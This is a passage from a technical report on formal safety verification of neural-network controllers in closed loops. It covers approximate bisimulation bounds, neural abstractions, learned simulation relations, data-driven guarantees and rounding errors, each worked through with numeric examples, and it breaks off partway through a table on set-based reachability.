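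A bound for unlimited time is possible if one of the loops contracts. Let x be the state of the original loop and z the state of the loop with the replacement controller. Two effects can separate them in one step:

- At the state x, the two controllers' outputs differ by at most δ. If a change of 1 in the input changes the next state by at most b, this moves the next state by at most bδ.
- The replacement controller would take x and z to states at most L·|x − z| apart, where L is the contraction factor of the replacement loop.

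If the states are at most ε apart before the step, they are at most Lε + bδ apart after it. The precision ε is therefore valid if Lε + bδ ≤ ε, which for L below 1 means

ε ≥ bδ/(1 − L).

This is the grid condition with bδ in place of the cell half-width η. As before, it requires both loops to stay in the region where δ and L are valid.

Dropping the two outer units from the four-neuron controller leaves u = −0.8x. The gap between the two controllers' outputs is zero for x between −1 and 1 and grows to 0.2 at the ends of the domain, so δ = 0.2. The replacement loop is the linear abstraction from earlier, z(k+1) = 0.2z(k), so L = 0.2. Since b = 1, ε = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

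The exact precision found earlier for this pair is 0.2. The bound is higher because it assumes the full gap between the controllers at every step, even though they agree once the first step brings the state inside [−1, 1].

The same argument works with the original loop's contraction factor, 0.4, so the engineer can use whichever loop contracts faster. The table compares this replacement with the two merged controllers.

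| Replacement | δ | L | ε | Largest deviation from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer units dropped, u = −0.8x | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Units merged with constant 0, u = −0.6x | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Units merged with constant −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.04 |

The last controller is useless as an abstraction. Its loop stays at 1 forever if it starts there, while the original goes to 0.

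Even the best replacement loses precision. If the engineer puts a grid of 40 cells on the loop 0.2z, rounding adds 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, for a total of about 0.31, compared with 0.083 for the same grid on the original loop. Replacing the controller is therefore worthwhile only if the original network is too large to analyse.

Installing the smaller controller would avoid the error of 0.25, but it can change how the vehicle performs. At state 2, the original controller applies an input of −1.4, while the smaller one applies −1.6. The smaller controller brings the state closer to 0, but it would not work with an actuator limited to inputs of magnitude 1.5.

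### Tests on closed loops

*Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Lal and Prabhakar, 2023) uses neuron merging inside a closed loop. Each weight in the merged network is an interval that contains all the weights it replaces. The merged network is meant to cover every output of the original network, so it is a one-way abstraction and needs no separate bound on δ.

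They tested this on a cart driven by a rotor, with four state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Merging the neurons in each layer into seven reduced the average time for one pass through the loop from 13.73 to 0.11 seconds in a two-step analysis. But the width of the computed range for one state variable grew from 0.2 to about 31 million. With 13 neurons per layer, it was still about 7 million.

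A sound over-approximation must contain the original network's range, but some published ranges for the merged network don't, so only the orders of magnitude are informative here. Merging worked better for ACAS Xu networks outside a control loop. Merging neurons in pairs was enough to prove an output bound for all four networks tested, but groups of four or eight were too coarse.

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, return to ordinary networks and compare closed loops that have the same plant but different controllers. To allow for the states drifting apart, they require the controllers g₁ and g₂ to satisfy

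‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ ≤ K·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + c

for all states x₁ and x₂ in the domain (they use other letters for K and c). When the states are equal, this reduces to a bound c on the output gap. They check the condition with a joined network that outputs both the distance between the two inputs and the distance between the two outputs.

For a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), they prove that two loops that start in the same state differ after k steps by at most

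‖B‖·c·(1 + h + h² + … + h^(k−1)), where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·K.

Their main test is a simulated rocket landing. The state is the rocket's height and speed, and the controller sets the thrust. They trained five networks with two to six hidden layers by reinforcement learning, and compared them in pairs, starting from a height of 60 and a speed of 40. They also tried a variant of the plant that reduces height and speed by 20 per cent at each step, because its h can be below 1. In the table, K = 1 and c = 2. The bounds for ten steps are theirs, and those for 100 steps follow from the same formula.

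| Plant | h | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 1.101 | 3.20 | About 30,000 |
| Variant | 0.901 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

The bound for the rocket limits the sum of the deviations in height and speed. At a speed of 40, the rocket descends only about 0.4 in ten steps, so a bound of 3.20 barely constrains its height. Habeeb and colleagues report that the actual deviations were always smaller than the bound, and usually much smaller when h was above 1. They consider a tighter bound crucial for transferring safety proofs.

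Part of the problem is that h, like the Lipschitz bounds discussed earlier, does not depend on whether the controller counteracts the plant. For the four-neuron controller and −0.8x, the condition holds with K = 0.8 and c = 0.2, which gives h = 1.8 and a bound of 89 after ten steps.

An engineer can avoid this by moving the linear part that the two controllers share into the plant. Here both contain −0.8x, so the plant becomes 0.2x. The remaining parts of the controllers differ by at most 0.2 for any two states, so K can be as close to zero as we like. Then h is about 0.2, and the bound stays at about 0.25 forever, the same as before.

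Habeeb and colleagues consider approximate bisimulation too strong for this problem because it would require two networks to have outputs within ε whenever their inputs are within ε. This is a fair objection to relating the networks on their own, but a relation between closed loops only requires the next states to be within ε. A contracting loop can satisfy this, as the four-neuron example does.

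Retraining may also change a network too much for this kind of proof transfer. In a test on small networks, Habeeb and colleagues shifted every weight and constant up or down at random by a fixed amount, and the required c rose steeply with that amount. When two networks failed the condition, the tool usually found a counterexample within seconds, but proving the condition took longer, especially for larger networks.

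### Copying a controller that is already safe

The comparisons above measure the gap between two finished networks. One can also choose the permitted gap first, design a controller that remains safe despite an error of that size, and then train a network to copy the controller.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) does this for model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the plant to plan its inputs for the next N steps, applies the first, and plans again from the new state. It can respect limits on states and inputs, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may be too slow for a small onboard computer. With a neural network that approximates the controller, the computer only has to evaluate a fixed function.

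The method has four steps:

1. Choose the largest output gap δ that the network may have.
2. Design the MPC controller to tolerate this gap. Its planned inputs must stay at least δ inside the allowed range, and its planned states must also keep a margin from their limits.
3. Compute the MPC input for a dense set of sample states.
4. Train the network until its error at every sample is at most δ₀, a number smaller than δ.

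The margin in the second step grows along the plan. Suppose one step of the plant multiplies the distance between two states by at most Lₓ, and a change of 1 in the input changes the next state by at most b. After n steps, the planned state can be wrong by

bδ·(Lₓⁿ − 1)/(Lₓ − 1).

With Lₓ = 1.2, b = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.37 after five steps, 1.3 after ten and 2.4 after thirteen. If the state has to stay in [−2, 2], the margin leaves no allowed states by step thirteen. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may grow with the horizon and, in extreme cases, leave the controller without a feasible plan. If Lₓ is above 1, a further condition on the end of the plan also reduces the permitted δ with every step added to the horizon.

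The third and fourth steps bound the gap between samples. If a state is at distance r from a sample, the network's error there is at most

δ₀ + (L_MPC + L_NN)·r,

where the two constants limit how quickly the MPC controller and the network can change. Every state must therefore have a sample within (δ − δ₀)/(L_MPC + L_NN). If both constants are 2, δ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.01, this distance is 0.01. Covering [−2, 2] then takes 200 samples with one state variable. A uniform grid with four variables, using the largest difference in any coordinate as the distance, takes 1.6 billion.

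If the network's output differs from the MPC's by less than δ, the safety proof for the MPC loop also holds for the network's closed loop. The abstraction is the MPC loop with an input disturbance of up to δ. Setting this disturbance equal to the network's error reproduces every step of the network's loop, which gives a one-way simulation with zero error. The network's loop doesn't have to contract, because the MPC design already allows for the disturbance at every step.

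An MPC controller can change abruptly when a different limit starts to affect its plan, so the constant L_MPC applies only within regions where the controller changes smoothly. The guarantee therefore requires each state to have a nearby sample from the same region. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that dense sampling alone does not ensure this, because the regions can have any shape. A thin region could lie between the samples, so the engineer has to choose the sample spacing by heuristics.

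The method gives no bound for states on the boundaries between regions. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that these boundaries have zero volume and that random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the state. The probability of landing on a boundary is then zero, so they state that the final guarantee holds "almost surely". The guarantee also depends on valid Lipschitz constants, but some of the suggested methods only estimate L_MPC.

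Earlier methods checked the gap between the network and the MPC controller on random samples, which gave a statistical guarantee. The method of Alsmeier and colleagues gives a deterministic guarantee, except at the boundaries, if its conditions hold. In their simulations of a chemical reactor with four state variables, the network reproduced the MPC controller's closed-loop behaviour with less online computation. The safety margins can reduce performance, because they keep the MPC controller from operating close to its limits, where the best plan may lie.

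### Restricting the controller before training

Another option is to allow only controllers whose closed loops are easy to abstract. The simplest restriction limits the gain, which is how strongly the controller's output responds to a change in the state. For the plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), if the controller's slope must stay between −0.05 and 0.05, the closed loop's slope stays between 0.85 and 0.95, so L is at most 0.95 whichever controller training produces.

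The restriction also makes the controller slow. If the controller outputs zero when the state is 0, each step can reduce the distance to 0 by at most 15 per cent, whereas the unrestricted controller −0.9x would bring the state to 0 in one step.

A gain limit alone can't guarantee contraction for the plant x + u, because a controller that always outputs zero satisfies every limit and leaves L = 1. The engineer can instead fix a linear controller that stabilises the plant and let a network adjust it, for example with u = −x + r(x). The closed loop is then x(k+1) = r(x(k)), so keeping the slope of the network r between −0.4 and 0.4 guarantees L ≤ 0.4. The four-neuron controller has this form, with r equal to the closed-loop function f. The slope limit would rule out the retrained version with a slope of −1.3 between 1.4 and 1.5.

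Stability conditions imposed during training, such as the contraction inequality that Davydov and Harapanahalli and colleagues use, are less restrictive because they apply to the whole closed loop. The controller can respond strongly in some places as long as the loop satisfies the inequality.

#### Choosing safe gains for each cell

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) build the abstraction before training the controller. A ReLU network has the form u = Kx + b, with fixed K and b, on each of its linear pieces. Sun and Shoukry divide the state space into cells and the possible values of K and b into boxes. For each cell and box, they compute every state the plant could reach in one step and draw arrows from that cell to the cells containing those states.

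They then keep only the boxes that are safe for each cell. Suppose the next state is x + u, the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.1, the cell is [0.5, 1], and b = 0. If K is between −0.9 and −0.6, the next state is between 0.05 and 0.4, so this box is safe and is kept. If K is between −1.2 and −0.9, the next state can be as low as −0.2, so the whole box is excluded, even though K = −1 would be safe. Dividing the box in two would recover some of the excluded controllers.

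The system must avoid a cell with no safe box as it would an obstacle, so boxes that lead to that cell are unsafe too. The system may start from any of the remaining cells.

Sun and Shoukry train a local network for each cell, or for a group of cells that share a box, and adjust its weights during training to keep its values of K and b in a safe box. They then combine the local networks into one controller. The safety proof covers every controller whose values of K and b stay in these boxes, so the engineer can retrain within the boxes without a new proof.

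This guarantee doesn't cover reaching a goal, since a vehicle that stands still may be safe. Whether the vehicle reaches its goal depends on how well training went. Sun and Shoukry use the abstraction to select promising boxes, verify the trained controller, and retrain some of the local networks if the controller fails verification. They demonstrate the method in simulation and on a real robotic vehicle.

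The number of combinations can be large because the grid covers both states and controller parameters. With four state variables and one input, K has four entries and b has one, so the grid has nine dimensions. Dividing each into ten intervals gives a billion combinations of cells and boxes.

#### One action per cell

A stricter version applies the same input throughout each cell. The feedback refinement relation supports this kind of controller. To convert the four-neuron controller, the engineer can divide [−2, 2] into 40 cells and apply in each cell the input that g gives at its grid point. A list of 40 numbers then replaces the network. For the plant x + u, each step shifts a whole cell by a fixed amount, so an exact one-way abstraction is easy to compute.

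However, states in the same cell no longer move closer together, and the closed loop can behave worse near its target. Starting from 1.5, the original loop approaches 0 and stays positive. The converted loop goes through 0.37, 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 and −0.03, then alternates between 0.01 and −0.03 forever. If the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.02, the conversion makes a safe system unsafe.

The converted loop is still safe if the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.1, because a trajectory that starts in [1.5, 2] can't fall below −0.04. With 160 cells, the lowest possible state is −0.01, so the loop is safe even if the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.02. Here the finer grid improves the controller itself, whereas the earlier grids only made the abstraction of an unchanged controller more precise.

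## Learning the abstraction or the relation and certifying it

An engineer who can't change the controller can still use machine learning to find the abstraction or its relation to the concrete system. Training only fits a finite set of samples, so a separate check must prove that the result meets the required conditions at every state. A sound check rejects any result that fails them, so bad training can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

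The multi-resolution algorithm already works this way, using a clustering algorithm to make the guess and an SMT solver to check it. Other methods learn a neural network or a decision tree, and some of them use a weaker check.

### Neural abstractions

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a network N to approximate the right-hand side of a differential equation dx/dt = f(x). This network is a model of the whole system, not a controller. If N(x) is within e of f(x) at every state in the domain, the abstraction is

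dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ e,

where the disturbance d can change at any moment. The bound e limits the error in the rate of change, so it is not the precision ε, which limits the distance between outputs.

Setting d equal to the error f(x) − N(x) reproduces every trajectory of the concrete system, as in the proof for a network that copies an MPC controller. The abstraction therefore simulates the concrete system with ε = 0, so proving safety only requires showing that the abstraction's reachable set avoids the unsafe set, with no extra margin. If the concrete system has its own disturbance of up to r, the network's error must be at most e − r.

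A CEGIS loop trains the network by minimising the sum of the errors at sampled states. The SMT solver dReal then searches the domain for a state where the error exceeds the bound, and the loop adds any such state, along with others near it, to the samples.

For example, suppose the level of a draining tank follows dx/dt = −√x, with x in [0, 1]. The slope of √x grows without limit near 0, so f has no Lipschitz constant. But two ReLU units give a reasonable fit:

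N(x) = −3·ReLU(x) + 2.25·ReLU(x − 1/9) − 1/24.

This network is never more than e = 1/24 ≈ 0.042 away from −√x. The second unit switches on at 1/9, so the abstraction has two modes:

- If x ≤ 1/9, dx/dt = −3x − 0.042 + d.
- If x ≥ 1/9, dx/dt = −0.75x − 0.292 + d.

This turns any ReLU network into a hybrid system with one mode for each combination of active units that occurs in the domain. Each mode is linear apart from a constant and the disturbance, so Abate and colleagues can compute the reachable set with SpaceEx, a tool for hybrid systems with such modes.

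H units, each on or off, have up to 2ᴴ combinations. To avoid testing them all, Abate and colleagues go through the units one at a time and branch only where a unit's switching boundary crosses the current region. One of their networks has 26 units and about 67 million possible combinations, but only eight occur.

They compared the method with Flow*, a tool that computes reachable sets from the original equations.

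| System | Time horizon | Modes | Flow* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.5 | 8 | 1.3 s | 215 s |
| Steam governor | 2.0 | 29 | 62 s | 219 s |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 12 | Error grew too large (1,034 s) | 308 s |
| Water tank | 2.0 | 6 | No result | 49 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 1.4 | 12 | No result | 19 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 1.5 | 32 | No result | 59 s |

Abate and colleagues describe performance on ordinary systems as comparable to that of Flow*, but this overstates their method's performance because Flow* was about 165 times faster on the jet engine. The stronger result is on systems without a Lipschitz constant. Flow* uses derivatives, which can be infinite there, while a neural abstraction needs only a bound on the difference between f and N. All six proofs cover short, fixed time horizons and systems with at most three variables.

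#### Why the relation goes one way

The abstraction allows any d up to e, but the concrete system has only one possible move from each state. In the tank example, if d is always 1/24, the abstraction follows dx/dt = −3x below 1/9, so it never empties. The real tank is empty two time units after it starts full. If the tank were required to be empty after three time units, checking the abstraction would give a false alarm.

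The two systems can be related in both directions if the concrete system contracts. In discrete time, the abstraction's next state from z is N(z) + d, which is at most 2e from f(z) because the network's error and the disturbance can each add up to e. The systems are then approximately bisimilar for any ε of at least 2e/(1 − L), by the same argument as for the grid. For the closed loop with the four-neuron controller, N(x) = 0.2x has e = 0.2, and L is 0.4, so ε = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

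This abstraction is therefore exact in the direction a safety proof needs, but only roughly accurate in the other. *S³* (2026), on optimising discrete abstractions, also defines a separate precision for each direction, and its condition for soundness is a forward precision of zero.

### Certifying larger networks

The check by dReal takes more time than any other step in *Neural Abstractions*, because the solver has to reason about the nonlinear function f and the network together. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, replace it with a method that uses only linear bounds on f:

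1. Divide the domain into boxes.
2. In each box, replace f by its first-order Taylor expansion, which is linear, plus an interval that contains the remaining error.
3. Use the network verifier Marabou to search the box for a state where N could be more than e from f, given that interval.
4. If Marabou finds such a state, calculate the true error there. If the true error is within the bound, the Taylor expansion was too crude, so split the box and try again. Otherwise, mark the box as a failure.

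Splitting works because the Taylor error shrinks quickly as the box gets smaller. For f(x) = x² and a box of half-width r around c, the first-order expansion is c² + 2c(x − c) and the error is (x − c)², which is between 0 and r². Halving r divides the largest error by four.

The method first splits along variables that enter f nonlinearly, and eventually along any others that enter the network nonlinearly. It treats each component of f separately, so a linear component needs no splitting to make its expansion accurate. Different processors can check different boxes at the same time. The table gives some of the certification times, and "3 × 64" in it means three layers of 64 units.

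| System | Variables | Network | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 3 × 64 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 + 16 | 4.4 s | 27 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 3 × 64 | 19 s | Over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 0.18 s | 39 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 3 × 64 | 69 s | Over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 3 × 64 | 95 s | Over 1 hour |

These times cover only the proof of the error bound. Faster certification removes that bottleneck, but the engineer still has to compute the abstraction's reachable set, and a network with 192 units can have far more modes than SpaceEx can handle. Abate and colleagues note that tools for hybrid systems are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes.

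Mathiesen and colleagues also allow f to be a neural network, which matters for a closed loop with a neural controller. They use the tool CROWN to compute linear bounds on f instead of the Taylor expansion. In their largest test, f was a network with 4.2 million parameters and N had 67,000. Certifying e = 0.6 took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes, although the system, the Lorenz attractor, had only three variables. This system is chaotic, so even a certified model of it gives useful predictions only for a limited time.

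#### Bounds that differ between regions

The error bound can differ from box to box, which makes the disturbance depend on the state. This can remove false alarms, as the four-neuron loop shows. With N(x) = 0.2x and a disturbance of up to 0.2 everywhere, the abstraction can move from [1.5, 2] to any state in [0.1, 0.6], then to −0.18, and its reachable states eventually cover nearly all of [−0.25, 0.25]. This raises a false alarm if the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.1. But N equals f between −1 and 1, so the disturbance there can be zero. The abstraction then moves from [0.1, 0.6] to [0.02, 0.12] and stays positive forever, which proves safety.

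A certificate may also cover only part of the domain. Mathiesen and colleagues tested a network that takes an initial state and predicts the next 50 states of a system. Its mean squared error was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, but the check found 29 counterexamples with errors above 0.1. For initial states in the other 99.03 per cent of the domain, it certified that all 50 predictions are within 0.1 of the true states. A partial certificate is harder to use for a model that predicts one step at a time, because the trajectory also has to stay in the certified part.

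### Learning the relation

A neural abstraction is a new model, but sometimes the engineer already has two systems and wants to relate them. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) considers a source system, for which a controller exists, and a target system that should behave in the same way. The method assumes access to simulators of both systems but not to their equations. In this report's terms, the source is the abstraction and the target is the concrete system.

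The method trains two networks. One takes a pair of states and represents the relation. The other, an interface, takes the two states and the source's input and computes the target's input. For example, if the source follows z(k+1) = z(k) + v(k) and the target follows x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), the interface u = v + z − 1.1x makes their next states equal. The target alone is unstable, so the earlier kind of grid abstraction would not work for it, but the interface supplies the contraction through feedback.

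The relation requires the target to match every input of the source, so it works for any controller designed on the source. However, the definition only requires each initial state of the source to have a partner among the target's initial states, so a safety proof doesn't cover a vehicle that starts in a state without a partner.

#### From samples to the whole set

Nadali and colleagues consider only pairs of states whose outputs are within ε of each other. They cover this set with small boxes, sample the centre of each box, and do the same for the source's inputs and both sets of initial states. Training can make the conditions hold at the samples, but a validity condition based on Lipschitz constants is needed to extend them to the points in between.

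The principle is easiest to see with a function V(x, z) that is zero or negative for related pairs. Let W be the value of V after one step, which depends on x, z and the source's input v. The relation requires W ≤ 0 whenever V ≤ 0. Suppose every point has a sample within distance r, and a change of 1 in their arguments changes V by at most ℓ and W by at most ℓ′. It is then enough that

W ≤ −ℓ′r at every sample where V ≤ ℓr.

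Any related pair has V ≤ 0, so V is at most ℓr at the sample nearest the pair, and the condition applies there. W is at most ℓ′r larger at the pair than at that sample, so W ≤ 0 at the pair.

A suitable training loss is the sum of max(0, W + ℓ′r) over these samples, plus similar terms for the initial states and for pairs whose outputs are too far apart. The loss is zero only if the conditions hold at every sample with the required margin. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a comparable method to learn a function that proves incremental stability. Its loss includes a term for the validity condition, so training pushes the network towards satisfying that condition.

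The constant ℓ′ contains products of other Lipschitz constants. If V has a Lipschitz constant of 3, the interface has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and the target's next state changes by up to 1.1 per unit of state and 0.5 per unit of input, then ℓ′ can be 3·(1.1 + 0.5·2) = 6.3. With r = 0.01, the required margin is 0.063. Nadali and colleagues suggest bounding the networks' constants by their spectral norms. These bounds can be several times too high, as in the four-neuron example, and the engineer then needs a larger margin or more samples.

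*Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* includes case studies of a vehicle and a double inverted pendulum. According to the paper, its validity conditions remove the need to verify the networks after training. This is true only if the Lipschitz constants are valid, but the paper allows engineers to estimate unknown constants from samples. Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025) extend the approach to stochastic systems in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, with four case studies.

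### Bisimulation learning for discrete systems

*Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) learns an exact relation instead of an approximate one. The method divides the states of a program or protocol into classes, and each class becomes one state of the abstraction. A decision tree assigns states to classes with linear tests such as "x > y". A CEGIS loop builds the tree and adds a layer if the tree is too small to fit the samples.

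States in the same class must have the same observation, but they don't have to leave the class after the same number of steps. This makes the relation stutter-insensitive, where stuttering means taking steps within the class. To prove that stuttering ends, the method also learns a ranking function for each class, which assigns each state a natural number that decreases with every stuttering step. Since a natural number can't decrease forever, the system must eventually leave the class. The ranking function doesn't have to decrease in classes that the system never leaves.

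One example is a program that takes two integers and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The algorithm finds three classes of states. The program has finished in the first, will finish from the second, where both integers are positive, and runs forever from the third. In the second class, the sum of the two integers can serve as the ranking function. The abstraction preserves linear temporal logic without the "next" operator, which refers to exact steps.

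*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems where a state can have several successors. It requires a fixed limit k on the number of successors. The condition "some successor matches" then becomes "successor 1 matches, or successor 2 matches, …, or successor k matches", which an SMT solver can handle more easily. The extended method also supports requirements about the choices still open to a system. On these requirements, it outperformed existing tools for systems with very large or infinite state spaces.

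Both papers test the method on discrete systems, and the theory in *Branching Bisimulation Learning* assumes countably many states. The method doesn't suit real-valued disturbances, which can lead to infinitely many successors, or real-valued outputs, because states in a class must have identical observations. Even with finitely many observations, a continuous system may have no finite exact bisimulation.

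A system with a real-valued state can still have a small finite bisimulation. Suppose the only observation of the four-neuron loop is whether x ≤ −0.02. Every state above −0.02 stays above it, and every state at or below it eventually rises above it, so the two classes form a stutter-insensitive bisimulation. They prove safety from [1.5, 2], for which the uniform grid needed 80 cells. Two classes are enough because the abstraction discards the timing and the distance to the unsafe set, so the result can't be reused for another unsafe set or a moving obstacle. An engineer can also build a grid abstraction first, label each grid point by whether it is within ε of the unsafe set, and use bisimulation learning to shrink the resulting finite model.

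The term "bisimulation metric" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where it is usually a distance that is small if two states give similar rewards and lead to similar states. Researchers train networks to represent observations so that distances between the representations match this metric, which helps a controller ignore irrelevant details such as the background of a camera image. This training doesn't prove that the closed loop is safe. It only approximates the metric on sampled data, and normally no check bounds the error elsewhere. Two states can also be close in the metric although only one of them is near an obstacle, if the reward doesn't reflect that difference.

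### What the guarantee depends on

In *Neural Abstractions*, the work by Mathiesen and colleagues, and bisimulation learning, the solver has the system's equations, so the check covers every state in the domain. If the solver finishes and works correctly, the result can be wrong about the real plant only if the equations are wrong.

Without equations for the system, the engineer has to generalise from data. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred articles on this problem and distinguishes guarantees based on Lipschitz constants, statistics and the structure of the system.

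#### Estimated Lipschitz constants

A grid of samples and valid Lipschitz constants give a guarantee for every state of a system without noise. But if the constants come from data, the guarantee can be false. In the retrained version of the four-neuron loop, for example, f has a slope of −1.3 between 1.4 and 1.5. An engineer who samples f at −2, −1.5, −1, …, 2 never sees a slope steeper than 0.4 between neighbouring samples. At the sample 1.5, f is 0.23, so with L = 0.4 the engineer would conclude that f(1.4) is at most 0.23 + 0.4·0.1 = 0.27, but the true value is 0.36.

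A safety factor of two on L isn't enough in this example, and no fixed factor is enough in general, because a steep stretch can always fit between two samples. The simulation-gap functions of Sangeerth and Jagtap have the same risk.

#### Statistical guarantees

The scenario approach tests conditions at random, independent samples and bounds the probability that a new sample violates them. If a fixed candidate fails at a random sample with probability p, the chance that all n samples pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, this chance falls below one in a million at n = 13,809, regardless of the number of variables. Fitting the candidate to the same samples requires more of them, and the number usually grows with the number of adjustable parameters.

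The remaining 0.1 per cent can matter. With two variables, a square with 0.1 per cent of the domain's area is 3 per cent as wide as the domain. With six variables, a cube with 0.1 per cent of the volume is 32 per cent as wide. If that cube contains the states where trajectories settle, every run could end up in it. Sampling whole trajectories avoids this problem, but the guarantee then applies only to new runs that start from the same distribution, up to the same horizon, and still allows a few of them to fail.

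#### Structural guarantees

Knowing the form of the equations can considerably reduce the data needed. Suppose a noise-free system follows x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) with a and b unknown. If it moves from 1 to 0.5 with u = 0, then a = 0.5. If it next moves from 0.5 to 1.25 with u = 1, then b = 1, so these two steps determine the system for every state and input.

The data must be rich enough, which usually means that a matrix built from them has full rank. With the controller u = −0.2x, u is always the same multiple of x, so only a − 0.2b can be determined from even a million steps, not a and b separately. The engineer has to vary the input independently of x. Samari and colleagues report that such methods often need only one recorded trajectory. The model can also have fewer variables than the real system. *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) uses data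 to design the interface between such a reduced model and the full system.

If a loop is monotone, meaning that a larger state always leads to a larger next state, the image of a cell lies between the images of its two ends. The original four-neuron loop is monotone, so running it once from each of the 41 boundaries of 40 cells gives every cell's exact image. These images define the one-way abstraction used earlier to prove x ≤ −0.02 unreachable, so building it requires neither equations nor a Lipschitz constant. But the engineer has to know that the loop is monotone. The retrained loop isn't, and the engineer couldn't tell that from the samples at intervals of 0.5.

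### How many samples a Lipschitz guarantee needs

Suppose that the conditions hold at every sample with a margin of 0.1 and the tested quantity changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. The conditions then hold everywhere if every point is within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of a sample. If each coordinate covers an interval of length 4, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, this takes 4/0.04 = 100 samples per axis.

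The number of axes depends on what the engineer wants to certify. An error bound for a model requires sampling only the concrete state, while a relation requires sampling the concrete state, the abstract state and the abstraction's input. The last column assumes a million simulated steps per second.

| What the samples cover | Axes | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete state with 2 variables | 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 s |
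| Concrete state with 2, abstract state with 1 | 3 | 1 million | 1 s |
| Both states with 2, one input | 5 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| Both states with 4, one input | 9 | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years |

Sampling only pairs with close outputs, as Nadali and colleagues do, helps if the outputs include many of the variables. Suppose all four variables in the last row are outputs and ε = 0.1. Each variable of the abstract state can then differ from its concrete counterpart by at most 0.1, so it covers an interval of length 0.2 instead of 4. This divides the number of samples by about 20⁴ = 160,000 and reduces the time to 72 days. A seven-variable system like the spacecraft would still be far from feasible.

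Samari and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz and scenario approaches are both mainly suited to simulators, because they need many separate runs. Starting a real vehicle from a million chosen states is rarely practical. If the runs come from a simulator, the guarantee applies only to the simulator.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. A rounding error in the verifier can make it accept a false bound. For example, if the largest error of a neural abstraction is 0.10000001, a verifier that calculates 0.09999999 will wrongly certify e = 0.1. Solvers for linear programs also often accept small violations of their constraints. A verifier can avoid false proofs by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as careful implementations of interval arithmetic do. Otherwise, the engineer should certify a slightly smaller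 error bound than the safety proof needs.

Rounding also affects the installed controller, even if the proof itself is correct. Consider the controller

u = −0.8·(ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216)

for the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). In exact arithmetic, the two large numbers cancel on [−2, 2], so u = −0.8x and each step multiplies the state by 0.2. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If x is between 0 and 1, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the controller outputs 0. From 0.9, the exact loop moves to 0.18, while the real one stays at 0.9 forever. If states of 0.5 or more are unsafe after the first step, the proof for the exact network is correct and the installed controller is unsafe.

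Training is unlikely to produce such large weights, but smaller numbers that nearly cancel cause smaller errors of the same kind. Two computers can also get different outputs from the same network if they add the terms in different orders.

An engineer can treat rounding as an output gap δ between the exact controller and the installed one, and use the bound bδ/(1 − L) from the comparison of two controllers. When b = 1 and L = 0.2, rounding that changes the output by at most 0.00001 adds 0.0000125 to ε. For the controller with the large weights, δ is 0.8 and the bound is 1. The true deviation is also 1, because the installed loop stays at 1 when started there, while the exact loop converges to 0.

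## When to verify the closed loop directly instead

An engineer can also verify the closed loop without an abstraction, using one of two main methods. Set-based reachability encloses all the states the loop can reach, one step at a time. A barrier certificate proves that no trajectory can cross a boundary separating the initial states from the unsafe set.

### Set-based reachability

The tool starts with a set that contains every initial state. At each control step, it computes a set containing every output the network can produce for the current states, then a set containing every state the plant can reach with those inputs before the next step. For a continuous-time plant, the state set also covers the motion between control steps, so the proof needs no extra margin for it. The loop is safe up to the last computed step if no state set touches the unsafe set.

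The enclosures are usually larger than the true sets. One cause is that a simple tool forgets which input belongs to which state. Suppose the closed loop with the four-neuron controller starts in [1.5, 2]. The controller's outputs are then between −1.4 and −1.1. Adding the two intervals gives next states from 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1 to 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, although the controller never applies −1.4 at the state 1.5. The error grows at every step:

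| Step | True states | Enclosure from adding intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
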